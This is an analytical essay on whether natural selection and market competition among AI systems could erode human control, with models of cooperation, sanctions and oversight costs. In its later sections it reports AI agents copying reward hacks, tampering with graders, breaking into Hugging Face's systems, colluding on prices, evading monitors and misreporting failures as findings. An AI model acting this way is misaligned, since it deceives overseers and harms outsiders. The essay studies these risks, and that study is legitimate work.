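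Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people select without a central plan. Medieval farmers developed their crops and dogs this way, and they produced great variety because they wanted different things. He thinks diverse buyers likewise make it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same bad trait. That seems right where buyers want different things. But competition makes companies in very different industries want some of the same things, such as lower costs and faster decisions, and a trait that helps with those could spread almost everywhere.

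Copying between developers could speed this up. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, a bacterium can pick up a resistance gene from a quite different lineage without needing the right mutation to occur in its own. Bacteria often swap genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics, which counts against Boudry and Friederich's view that borrowing weakens natural selection by mixing lines of descent. A company that copies a rival's successful training method could also copy a flaw that neither company has noticed.

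Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that farmers breed animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets people control it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program, like AlphaGo, models only its game, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write software and use the internet.

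Finally, AI systems are taking over some of the breeding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, AI agents modify their own code, and the successful versions become the parents of later ones. Lo and Zhao describe a newer system, AIDE², in which an AI research agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine become parents, so this is still domestication.

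If AI systems chose the tests as well, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to plan their own evolution with foresight, which wouldn't be blind selection either. They are probably right, but that wouldn't help people much. Selection can be outside human control without being blind, and people would then depend on the goals of the AI systems directing it.

### When would AI become an evolving population of its own?

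Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term *evolvable AI* for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, their paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs that compete for memory and processing time, is a small, safely contained ecosystem. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone designing them.

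Some researchers think that when AI becomes able to keep evolving greater complexity may matter more than when it matches human intelligence. An evolving population of AI systems could be dangerous long before it reaches human intelligence. It could also be very hard to remove, because any incomplete attempt to destroy it would leave the systems that were best at escaping, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. These researchers therefore want AI reproduction to stay under central human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that control must be "absolute and complete".

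Boudry agrees about the antibiotics and even expects some AI systems to "go feral", by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and defenders would have tame AI systems on their side. Domestication may also leave a system poorly equipped to survive alone. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes such handicaps but notes that many domesticated species have returned to the wild despite them.

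In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think they make an ecosystem scenario possible. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a threat of irreversible damage justifies acting before the science is certain. This principle gives a reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that the danger is close.

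In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed a different outcome, in which humans and AI could one day form a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggests the human-AI merger might begin when competition between cultures turns into faster competition between combinations of a culture and its AI.

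According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, humans and AI would fully merge only if the combined human–AI systems varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation, so that selection acted on the whole. Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that parents could pass copies of their AI devices to their children. Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats a central AI that shapes people but doesn't reproduce with them as a separate route. Today's chatbots look more like this central AI, since millions of people share a few models.

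A merger between people and AI wouldn't guarantee people any influence, though it could sound friendlier than a takeover. Our cells descend from a merger of two ancient microbes. One of them survives inside nearly all our cells as the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and can no longer live by itself.

### What would have to be true for selection to escape human direction?

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five properties to check before deciding whether an AI system could start an evolving lineage. Most of them hold to some degree in late 2026.

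| Property | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems can create new copies of themselves | Yes, in experiments |
| Prompts, memories, code or other changes persist in later versions | Yes |
| Something generates new variants | Yes, and AI systems now do some of this themselves |
| Some variants do better than others | Yes, though mostly by standards that people set or through people's purchases |
| Systems can act on the outside world, for example through browsers and cloud computing | Yes, for many agents, within the access people give them |

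Independence is the main thing AI systems still lack for selection to become feral. They would have to obtain their own computing power, keep copying themselves with variations over many generations, and survive people's attempts to stop them. Harris noted in April 2026 that people still controlled computing resources, and Müller and colleagues wrote in July that evolvable AI might be only in its early stages.

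People could also lose control in a less dramatic way that fits the structural chain better. Suppose the makers of the three sales agents all dislike the lax one, but any company that refuses to sell it goes bankrupt. People still approve every copy, so the agents are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, but companies can't reject the lax agent and stay in business. This could happen without self-copying AI if lax systems had a large enough advantage and no law or agreement removed it. Companies already compete in this way, but nobody has shown that the advantage is large enough across the economy to leave them without a choice.

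## Does selection favour selfish or cooperative AI systems?

The Price equation applies equally to the spread of strict and lax sales agents, so Hendrycks needs a reason to think that the traits that spread will usually be bad for people. He argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness unless something sustains cooperation, and that most of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature wouldn't work between AI systems and humans.

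Part of his case is that an AI agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than a strictly law-abiding one. It can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. It may rarely do so, but it will gain an advantage when it does. This is a good argument when nobody can tell the two agents apart, but it is weaker when buyers can, because a client may well pay more for an accountant who is unable to steal.

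Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and he usually counts an AI as selfish if it helps other AI systems but not people. By this definition, a payroll program that replaces a clerk could be selfish while doing what everyone else wants. The premise is alarming only if the selfish behaviour that spreads includes acts such as deception, resisting being switched off, or gathering power.

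### Would nature's routes to cooperation include people?

*Kin selection* can favour helping relatives because they share genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping them spreads if they gain more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

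Humans and AI systems share almost no heritable information, so their relatedness, *r*, is close to zero, and no realistic benefit to us would be large enough for kin selection to favour AI altruism towards us. Hendrycks states the inequality in Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. He notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't like AI to treat us the way we treat cows. But two copies of the same model have an *r* close to 1, so kin selection would favour almost any help between them that benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper, including help hiding something from people.

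*Direct reciprocity* means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a person, and a returned favour is worth 3. On average, the AI gains by helping if people return the favour more than a third of the time. If AI becomes so capable that a human favour is worth only half a unit, it loses by helping even when people always return the favour. Hendrycks expects this to happen, and points out that humans often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

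In *indirect reciprocity*, a reputation for being helpful leads others to help in return. Hendrycks gives much the same answer here, that people will have too little to offer for their good opinion to matter. He doesn't consider whether AI systems might distrust a system that cheats humans. Such distrust could protect people, but a farmer can slaughter cattle without losing the trust of other farmers, so AI systems would have to regard people as members of the same community.

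*Group selection* favours groups whose members help each other. Hendrycks thinks groups of AI systems would do better without humans once humans contributed nothing. He also warns that group selection can make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often kind to members of their own troop and vicious to other troops.

He is more hopeful about punishment. Human groups often band together against a bully or would-be dictator, and he suggests that AI systems, with human help, could do the same to a dangerous AI. But the anthropologist Christopher Boehm observed that people with predatory tendencies mostly hide them when they expect punishment, so the tendencies survive. An AI that recognised a test could similarly behave well only until the test ended, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Such a coalition would also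 fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if its members turned on people.

Hendrycks also doesn't expect AI to become kind simply by becoming wise. For that to happen, reasoning would have to lead to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans when AI acted on them, and AI would have to obey them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three conditions holding.

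Much of this argument concerns a time when people have nothing useful to offer. It applies less to the years before then, when AI systems still need human customers, engineers and electricity companies. The effect of selection in those years depends on how people use their influence, which Hendrycks did not model.

### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen also disliked some of the anecdotes Hendrycks used instead. He thought one of them, about people in colonial Delhi breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, was probably false.

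Cowen wanted a model to include how people choose and reward AI systems. People will copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least at first, so early AI should evolve to please us. He doubted that many people would choose ruthless systems, since few of us look for ruthless employees. People can also write contracts that reward AI systems for good results, as they do with human workers. If the systems still did no work, people would stop investing in them, so selection would disfavour laziness.

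Both points are reasonable, but Cowen himself limited them to the period in which people still choose and pay. A program can also please people without being good for them, as in Harris's model, where programs could gain by fooling their evaluators. A useful model therefore has to include people's mistakes as well as their preferences, and let people's influence change over time.

Two models from November 2026 do this. They define "alignment" differently, and neither definition is the same as intent alignment. In one, an action is aligned if it spends resources on a service to people, whatever the AI's motive. In the other, an AI is aligned to the extent that it gives weight to human well-being when it acts.

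### Helping people as insurance

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao built the first model, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They divide AI systems into *lineages*, each a set of copies that share heritable behaviour, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, a copy either devotes a fraction *c* of its resources to a service for people or uses all of them to copy itself.

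At first sight, AI lineages that help humanity should lose out to those that don't. Helping uses up some of their resources, and if it makes humanity richer, people have more to spend on every lineage, including those that did nothing. A general benefit to humanity therefore can't make helpful AI spread.

The risk of a shared failure can make helpfulness spread. Copies in a lineage may use the same model weights, data centres and power supply, so one fault can disable them all, and they then need someone to restore them. If people mainly restore the copies that have been helpful, a helpful lineage loses a little in ordinary times but recovers better after a disaster.

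Suppose that helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources and a shared failure happens once in 20 rounds, as in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations. Suppose also that people restore every helpful copy and no others.

| How the lineage behaves | Ordinary round | Round with a failure | Copies after 20 rounds, from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies help | × 2.0 | × 0 | 0 |
| Half the copies help | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | About 99,000 |
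| All copies help | × 1.8 | × 1.0 | About 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. The lineage in which every copy helps is protected against the failure, but grows more slowly than that protection requires. Selection favours a lineage in which only some copies help, although no AI in the model cares about people or plans for disasters.

### Two thresholds for useful help

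People will sometimes restore the wrong systems, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each generation and *s* the accuracy of people's targeting. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so an *s* of one half is no better than chance. Let *a* be the AI's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. If people offer restoration but no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

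share = *p* / *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / *r* − (1 − *p*) *a* / *r*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1

A negative result counts as zero, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the insurance value of helping. The second is the value lost because people also rescue unhelpful copies, and the third is the value lost because AI can rescue itself.

Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If targeting is 95% accurate, that figure falls to 14.6%. If AI can also do a tenth as much repair as people can, it falls to 3.7%.

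With the same costs and risks, selection favours helping people only when targeting is more than 85.5% accurate, even if AI can't repair itself at all. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no help once AI's own repair capacity reaches about 20% of people's. AI systems could therefore still depend heavily on people when selection no longer favours helping them.

People can do much better if they also reward helpful systems in ordinary times. Selection favours helping all the time if *rB* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. With 95% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward of just over 11% is enough. Lo and Zhao note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. This answers part of Hendrycks's argument, because AI systems don't have to be related to us to cooperate, as long as the benefits of helping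 us go mainly to those that help. It also supports Cowen's belief that good contracts could make a large difference.

### How the insurance can fail

The conditions that make helping people worthwhile for an AI lineage can disappear as AI develops. A lineage could put resources into its own repair systems instead of into people. Once repair systems give more protection for the same resources, selection eliminates helping entirely rather than gradually reducing it.

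Growth in the AI population can have the same effect, even if technology doesn't improve. If people can provide only a fixed amount of repair, each copy gets less as the population grows, so self-repair becomes relatively more important. If the population can keep growing without people, the share of helpful behaviour eventually falls to zero, even if people judge AI systems as accurately as before.

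People may also stop checking carefully which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and even those who don't check may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two heritable types, and the careless type multiplies faster unless careful people get some extra benefit and enough others are already careful. Human evolution is far too slow for this to matter soon, but companies and customers could stop checking within a few years, since those that skip the checks save money and still benefit from other people's vigilance.

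The people restoring AI systems also won't usually be acting for humanity. After an outage, a social media company would probably first restore the systems that earn it the most, even if they were bad for users. In the model, this would count as poor targeting even if the company's engineers identified those systems perfectly.

### Why some alignment may be too little

Selection might favour some helpful behaviour but not enough for people to survive. Suppose an unhelpful copy does half as much harm to people as a helpful copy does good. Leaving aside humanity's own growth, AI activity benefits people overall only if copies help more than a third of the time. If selection favours copies that help only 20% of the time, the human population shrinks even though AI is still partly helpful.

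This happens in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, but slowly. At the start, people control which systems can spread, and the AI population is very helpful. For the first human generation after that control ends, copies still help at least 87% of the time on average. Helpfulness takes a median of 12 to 45 human generations, across three cases, to get close to its long-run level. Good behaviour soon after people gave up control would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

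Chance can also affect the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran the model twice from the same starting point, using a version in which a larger human population can provide more repair. People flourished in the run that had five shared failures during the first human generation. In the other run, which had only one, AI grew so quickly that people declined before they could make helping worthwhile. People got ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

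If AI systems depend completely on people for repairs, the human population can't dwindle to nothing, because the AI population collapses first and people recover. Butler's hope that machines would treat people well while they needed them is then roughly right, though the human population may still go through severe declines.

Lo and Zhao also find that when people misjudge AI systems, harsher penalties can favour systems that only look helpful or that escape control.

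The model shows that both hopeful and catastrophic outcomes are possible, but not which is more likely. Lo and Zhao say that its main quantities are difficult to estimate and that its thresholds aren't forecasts. They also assume that an AI working only for its own growth harms people. An AI that ignored people and took nothing they needed would not drive them extinct just by failing to help.

### A bargain with a stronger partner

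Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines a similar hope with a model of bargaining. *Mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

- P1: Mutualism between humans and AI lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
- P2: People are better off only if they have enough leverage over AI or AI is aligned enough with them.
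- P3: As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage.
- C1: So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while AI stays aligned enough.
- P4: AI stays aligned enough only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants.
- C2: So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants.

P1 is true by definition, and Mohseni derives P2 and P4 from the model. P3 is an assumption. It would be false if new tasks kept appearing that only humans can do, or if people kept the power to impose very large costs on AI.

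In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third of them to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will trade resources for what they supply, but it will never give up more than it would lose without them. Its *independence* is the fraction of its output that it could produce alone. At an independence of 0.5, it would lose half its output without people, so it could give them a third of the resources and still gain from the trade. At 0.8, it would lose only a fifth, so it wouldn't give them a third. With these numbers, trade can keep people as well off as before only while AI's independence is below two-thirds.

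If economic growth made resources ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth of them and the limit would rise to 0.9. But a fully independent AI that didn't care about people would still gain nothing from giving them even a tiny share.

Even below the limit, a powerful AI only has to offer people slightly more than they would have if negotiations failed, which could be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's example, where AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, trade stops benefiting people when independence reaches about 0.34, roughly half the theoretical limit.

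People also lose leverage when they compete with each other. If several groups can supply what AI needs, it can make them compete until each receives no more than it would without a deal. Implicit alignment could therefore weaken even while AI still depends on human work, because no particular group of workers would be indispensable.

Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Mitochondria, for example, have long lived inside other cells. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after gaining another way to do the mitochondrion's work. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after motor vehicles and tractors replaced them.

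A fully independent AI might also leave people alone with everything they already had. Mohseni accepts this, but thinks an AI with insatiable goals would want their land, energy and materials. Under the same assumption, that AI finds ever more valuable uses for resources as it becomes more capable, the required alignment approaches perfection. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, and about 42% required near-perfect alignment. None did when AI's uses for resources did not become more valuable. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show how much the pessimistic results depend on this assumption.

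### When does a misaligned variant spread?

An AI that cares about people gives up resources that a less caring rival would keep. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give people a share *x*, and misaligned variants give nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q*, and a detected variant loses a fraction *σ* of its resources. The misaligned variant spreads if its expected loss, *σq*, is less than *x*.

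A *sanction* is any loss that monitors, developers, customers or the law impose on a misaligned variant, so it includes the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe.

Suppose aligned variants give people 10% of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones:

| | Sanction of 15% | Sanction of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to a misaligned variant | 7.5% | 15% |
| What a misaligned variant keeps | 92.5% | 85% |
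| What an aligned variant keeps | 90% | 90% |
| Result | The misaligned variant spreads | The misaligned variant dies out |

The break-even sanction is 20%, but it would rise to about 67% if aligned variants gave people a third of resources, the share they needed in the earlier example. More generous aligned systems therefore need a larger sanction to protect them from selfish rivals.

The situation is more fragile if AI systems do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors won't report other misaligned systems. Suppose monitors would catch half of all misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned, and the sanction is 30%. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below a third of the population, but take over if they start above that. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

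One very caring AI wouldn't be enough either. When it gives resources to people, every other AI that cares about them gets the same benefit without giving anything up. The generous AI grows more slowly, while those that care less keep their resources and gain a larger share of the economy.

The two models are more alike than their different starting points suggest. Lo and Zhao multiply the accuracy of people's targeting by the reward and compare the result with the cost of helping. Mohseni multiplies the chance of detection by the sanction and compares the result with the cost of generosity. Both models support a weaker claim than Hendrycks's: selection favours selfish AI unless people can tell which systems are helping them and give them enough incentive to help. The customers Cowen describes could do much of this, but only for qualities they can see.

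### Cheating spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how bad behaviour spreads among AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

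When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

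Examples of cheating had an even larger effect. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

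This last result reveals a gap in Mohseni's condition. The reviewer detected almost everything, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it and learn how to pass the test. Other agents can still learn a cheat after a sanction has removed its benefit, so people might also have to remove the example to contain cheating.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No label showed whether anyone's work had been accepted. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

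Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Warnings were much less effective when a cheat had already been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.

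The habit of cheating didn't always last. When agents continued the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, they cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

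These experiments are strong evidence that agents with fixed weights can pick up bad behaviour from one another, at least on programming tasks with an obvious way to cheat. They don't show natural selection favouring cheats, since no agent gained customers or descendants by cheating. But a behaviour's fitness includes how readily others imitate it, and a cheat that most agents copy as soon as they see it could spread much faster than one that spreads only as honest companies go bankrupt. The results for Claude suggest that developers can make a model resist copying cheats, although Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying them far more often than GPT-5.5.

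### Cooperation among AI systems can work against people

Some experiments apply selection to cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one from 2024 by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language-model agents repeatedly chose whether to donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the top half survived and gave advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably increase among those running on Gemini 1.5. Selection may not explain these differences, because the models may have tended to rewrite their strategies in a kinder or meaner direction whatever selection favoured, and the design can't rule this out.

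Newer models differ just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games from game theory. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Over four generations of OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If market competition were already pushing all AI towards selfishness, cooperation would probably have fallen at both companies. The trends look more like the effects of each developer's training choices. If so, people can still choose to make models cooperative, but a cooperative model may have an uncooperative successor.

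High scores in such games may not be good for people. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices, and customers pay £10 if the agents compete and £12 if they cooperate. In a game between the two agents, keeping prices high would count as cooperation, even though it would harm customers. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two market agents used strategic guidance from a language model to coordinate their prices.

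The mechanisms that Hendrycks considers could widen the gap between how much AI systems cooperate with each other and how much they cooperate with people. Copies of a model are closely related, can trade help, and may work in the same group, while people have less and less to offer them. The AI coalition that he proposes as a defence has the same weakness, because systems that are good at acting together against a dangerous AI would also be good at acting together against people.

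AI agents have already acted together in ways that harmed outsiders. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents, which put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test examined what the agents could do, so it is weak evidence about which systems a market would favour. But if a company had judged those agents only by how well they worked together, they might have scored very highly.

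## How large a competitive disadvantage must human oversight carry?

A company that pays people to check its AI agents can survive competition from a rival that doesn't, if the checking costs little enough. The Production Web and gradual disempowerment scenarios can happen only if the cost is large, or at least keeps adding up for a long time. The *oversight penalty*, *c*, is the fraction of its growth that an organisation or AI system gives up by keeping humans in control, relative to rivals that don't. If unsupervised companies grow by 20% a year and a supervised company grows by 18%, its penalty is roughly 10%.

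### How the penalty adds up

Suppose unsupervised rivals grow at a steady rate *g*. After a time *t*, they are *G* = e^(*gt*) times their original size. A supervised group grows at the lower rate (1 − *c*)*g*, so it becomes *G*^(1 − *c*) times its original size. Dividing its growth by theirs shows what has happened to its size relative to its rivals:

change in relative size = *G*^(1 − *c*) / *G* = *G*^(−*c*)

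If the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the results are:

| Oversight penalty | Growth of the supervised group | Relative size (start = 1) | Rival growth that would halve its relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 6,900-fold | 0.69 | About 34 million-fold |
| 10% | About 4,000-fold | 0.40 | About 1,000-fold |
| 50% | 100-fold | 0.01 | 4-fold |

The supervised group becomes far richer in every row, so it loses influence but not living standards. Its final share also depends on its starting share. If supervised companies begin with 90% of the economy, they end with 86% at a 4% penalty, 78% at 10% and only 8% at 50%.

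A given penalty does the same damage by the time the economy reaches a given size, however long the growth takes. An economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold, while one that doubles every year needs about 13. Faster growth does give people less time to notice and respond.

### Christiano's savers

Christiano used a similar calculation against Critch in 2021. He said that if the average owner saves 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%, spending the rest on things people value, that owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the owner's growth rate is about 4% below the average (1 − 95/99), and their share falls by about 31%. Their growth rate would have to be about 7.5% below the average for their share to fall by half. The loss is therefore smaller than Christiano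 estimated, which strengthens his argument.

The example is even more favourable to him than the falling share suggests. The owner who saves 95% spends five times the fraction of income that the others do, and even at the end, with a smaller share, still spends about 3.4 times as much as someone who started equally rich and saved 99%.

Christiano thought it would take very little to keep people safe and maintain their present quality of life, so he expected this sort of competition to have almost no effect, however long it lasted. He made an exception if aligning an AI system with its own operator turns out to be hard. Aligned systems might then be much less capable than unaligned ones, and the competitive disadvantage could be large. But the source of the danger would then be goal misspecification again.

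Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he disagreed about the early years, when several companies or countries have powerful AI and none is in charge. Those that want to preserve human values must agree with each other on how to do it, and he expected this coordination to take a lot of effort that those that only want to grow can avoid.

He gave no figure for the penalty, but the formula gives a rough idea of how large it must be for his argument to work. A 50% penalty that lasts only while rivals grow 100-fold leaves the supervised group at a tenth of its earlier relative size. If the penalty then falls to zero, the group stays at that relative size. With a 4% penalty, rivals would have to grow 10²⁵-fold before the group fell as far behind. A short period in which coordination greatly slows growth could therefore matter much more than a very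 long period of slightly lower saving.

Critch didn't show that coordination would reduce growth by anything like half. A head start would also help. Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that the leading powers could accept a large safety "tax" and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. A group that starts three times the size of its rivals but grows at a 10% lower rate stays ahead until they have grown about 59,000-fold. If its growth rate is 50% lower, it loses the lead once they have grown ninefold.

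### Costs that stop mattering and costs that don't

The savings example assumes that oversight always takes the same fraction of growth, but many kinds of oversight don't. If a company spends a tenth of its capital once on a monitoring system, it stays 10% smaller than its rivals, however much they all grow. Similarly, if oversight makes a group start a year late in an economy that doubles every year, the group stays at half its rivals' size.

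A fixed yearly bill, such as the cost of feeding a stable population, also does limited damage, because it takes up a smaller and smaller part of a group's income as the group grows. Suppose a group with capital *W* pays a fixed amount *F* each year, so its capital grows by *gW* − *F*. If *F* is a tenth of the first year's growth, the group ends up about 10% smaller than its rivals.

The competitive penalty for human oversight grows if a fixed number of people must approve every decision. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers who can each approve 50 decisions a day. It can make at most 50,000 decisions a day, so its penalty approaches 100% as its rivals continue to grow.

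| Form of oversight | Relative size after rivals grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| One payment of a tenth of capital | 0.90 |
| A fixed yearly bill that starts at a tenth of growth | 0.90 |
| A tenth of growth every year | 0.40 |
| Human approval of every decision, with reviewers already at full capacity | 0.0001 |

I think the difference between this table's first and last rows explains much of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch, although neither proposed either arrangement. Christiano was mostly discussing what people spend on themselves, which can stay low. The companies Critch describes lose business because their boards keep stopping work for meetings, and the loss grows with the number of decisions those meetings cover.

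### When a small delay loses everything

In high-speed trading, two programs may spot the same underpriced share. The faster one buys it, and the other gets nothing, even if it is only a millionth of a second slower. If a person takes one second to approve each purchase, the supervised program loses every such trade.

War could work similarly if a first strike destroyed the other side's ability to respond. Economists often model contests by giving a side of strength *x* a chance of winning equal to *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*), where *y* is the opponent's strength and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If oversight makes one side 4% weaker than its opponent, that side wins 49% of the time when *m* is 1, 40% when *m* is 10 and less than 2% when *m* is 100.

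A tiny penalty leads to near-certain defeat only at the last of these settings. A company that grows more slowly than its competitors keeps what it has and can change its methods later, but the loser of an extremely decisive contest may have nothing left to try again with. Christiano named wars and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways for competition to do harm.

It isn't clear that many real contests are so decisive. Weaker armies have often held out for years, and a state with a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one. Some kinds of oversight also take almost no time. A trading firm, for example, can switch off its program when losses reach a set limit, without approving each trade. This would be harder in a war, where switching off the weapons might itself mean defeat.

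### How taxes, liability and customers can cancel the penalty

Unsupervised companies can also face costs. If taxes, damages or lost customers take a fraction *u* of their growth, supervised companies keep up whenever *u* is at least *c*. For example, a tax that took 4% of unsupervised companies' growth would cancel a 4% penalty from supervision. Christiano noted that existing taxes move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

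Liability can do the same without anyone measuring oversight directly. Suppose supervision costs a company £4 million a year. Without it, the company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an accident that costs other people £200 million. If courts make the company pay, its expected loss is also £4 million a year, so it gains nothing by dropping supervision. A company with only £20 million in assets could go bankrupt instead of paying, so the law might also have to require insurance. The insurer would then charge for the risk every year, before any accident.

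Customers can cancel the competitive disadvantage of human oversight by paying more for supervised services. They have good reason to do so when they can tell which services are supervised and mistakes would hurt them, as with medical advice or bookkeeping, but much less reason when the mistakes would hurt strangers.

None of these remedies works well in an all-or-nothing contest, because a fine is useless against an enemy that has already won. They also become much harder to apply as oversight's competitive penalty grows. Cancelling a 50% penalty would mean halving the growth of every unsupervised rival, and companies could avoid the charge by moving to a country that didn't impose it.

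### What people still add

For many tasks today, human oversight is probably a competitive advantage, because AI working alone does worse than people working with AI. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

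Someone had to check GPT-6 Astra's work, as one mistake shows. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most of the experiment had worked, but anyone who relied on the summary would have learned something false.

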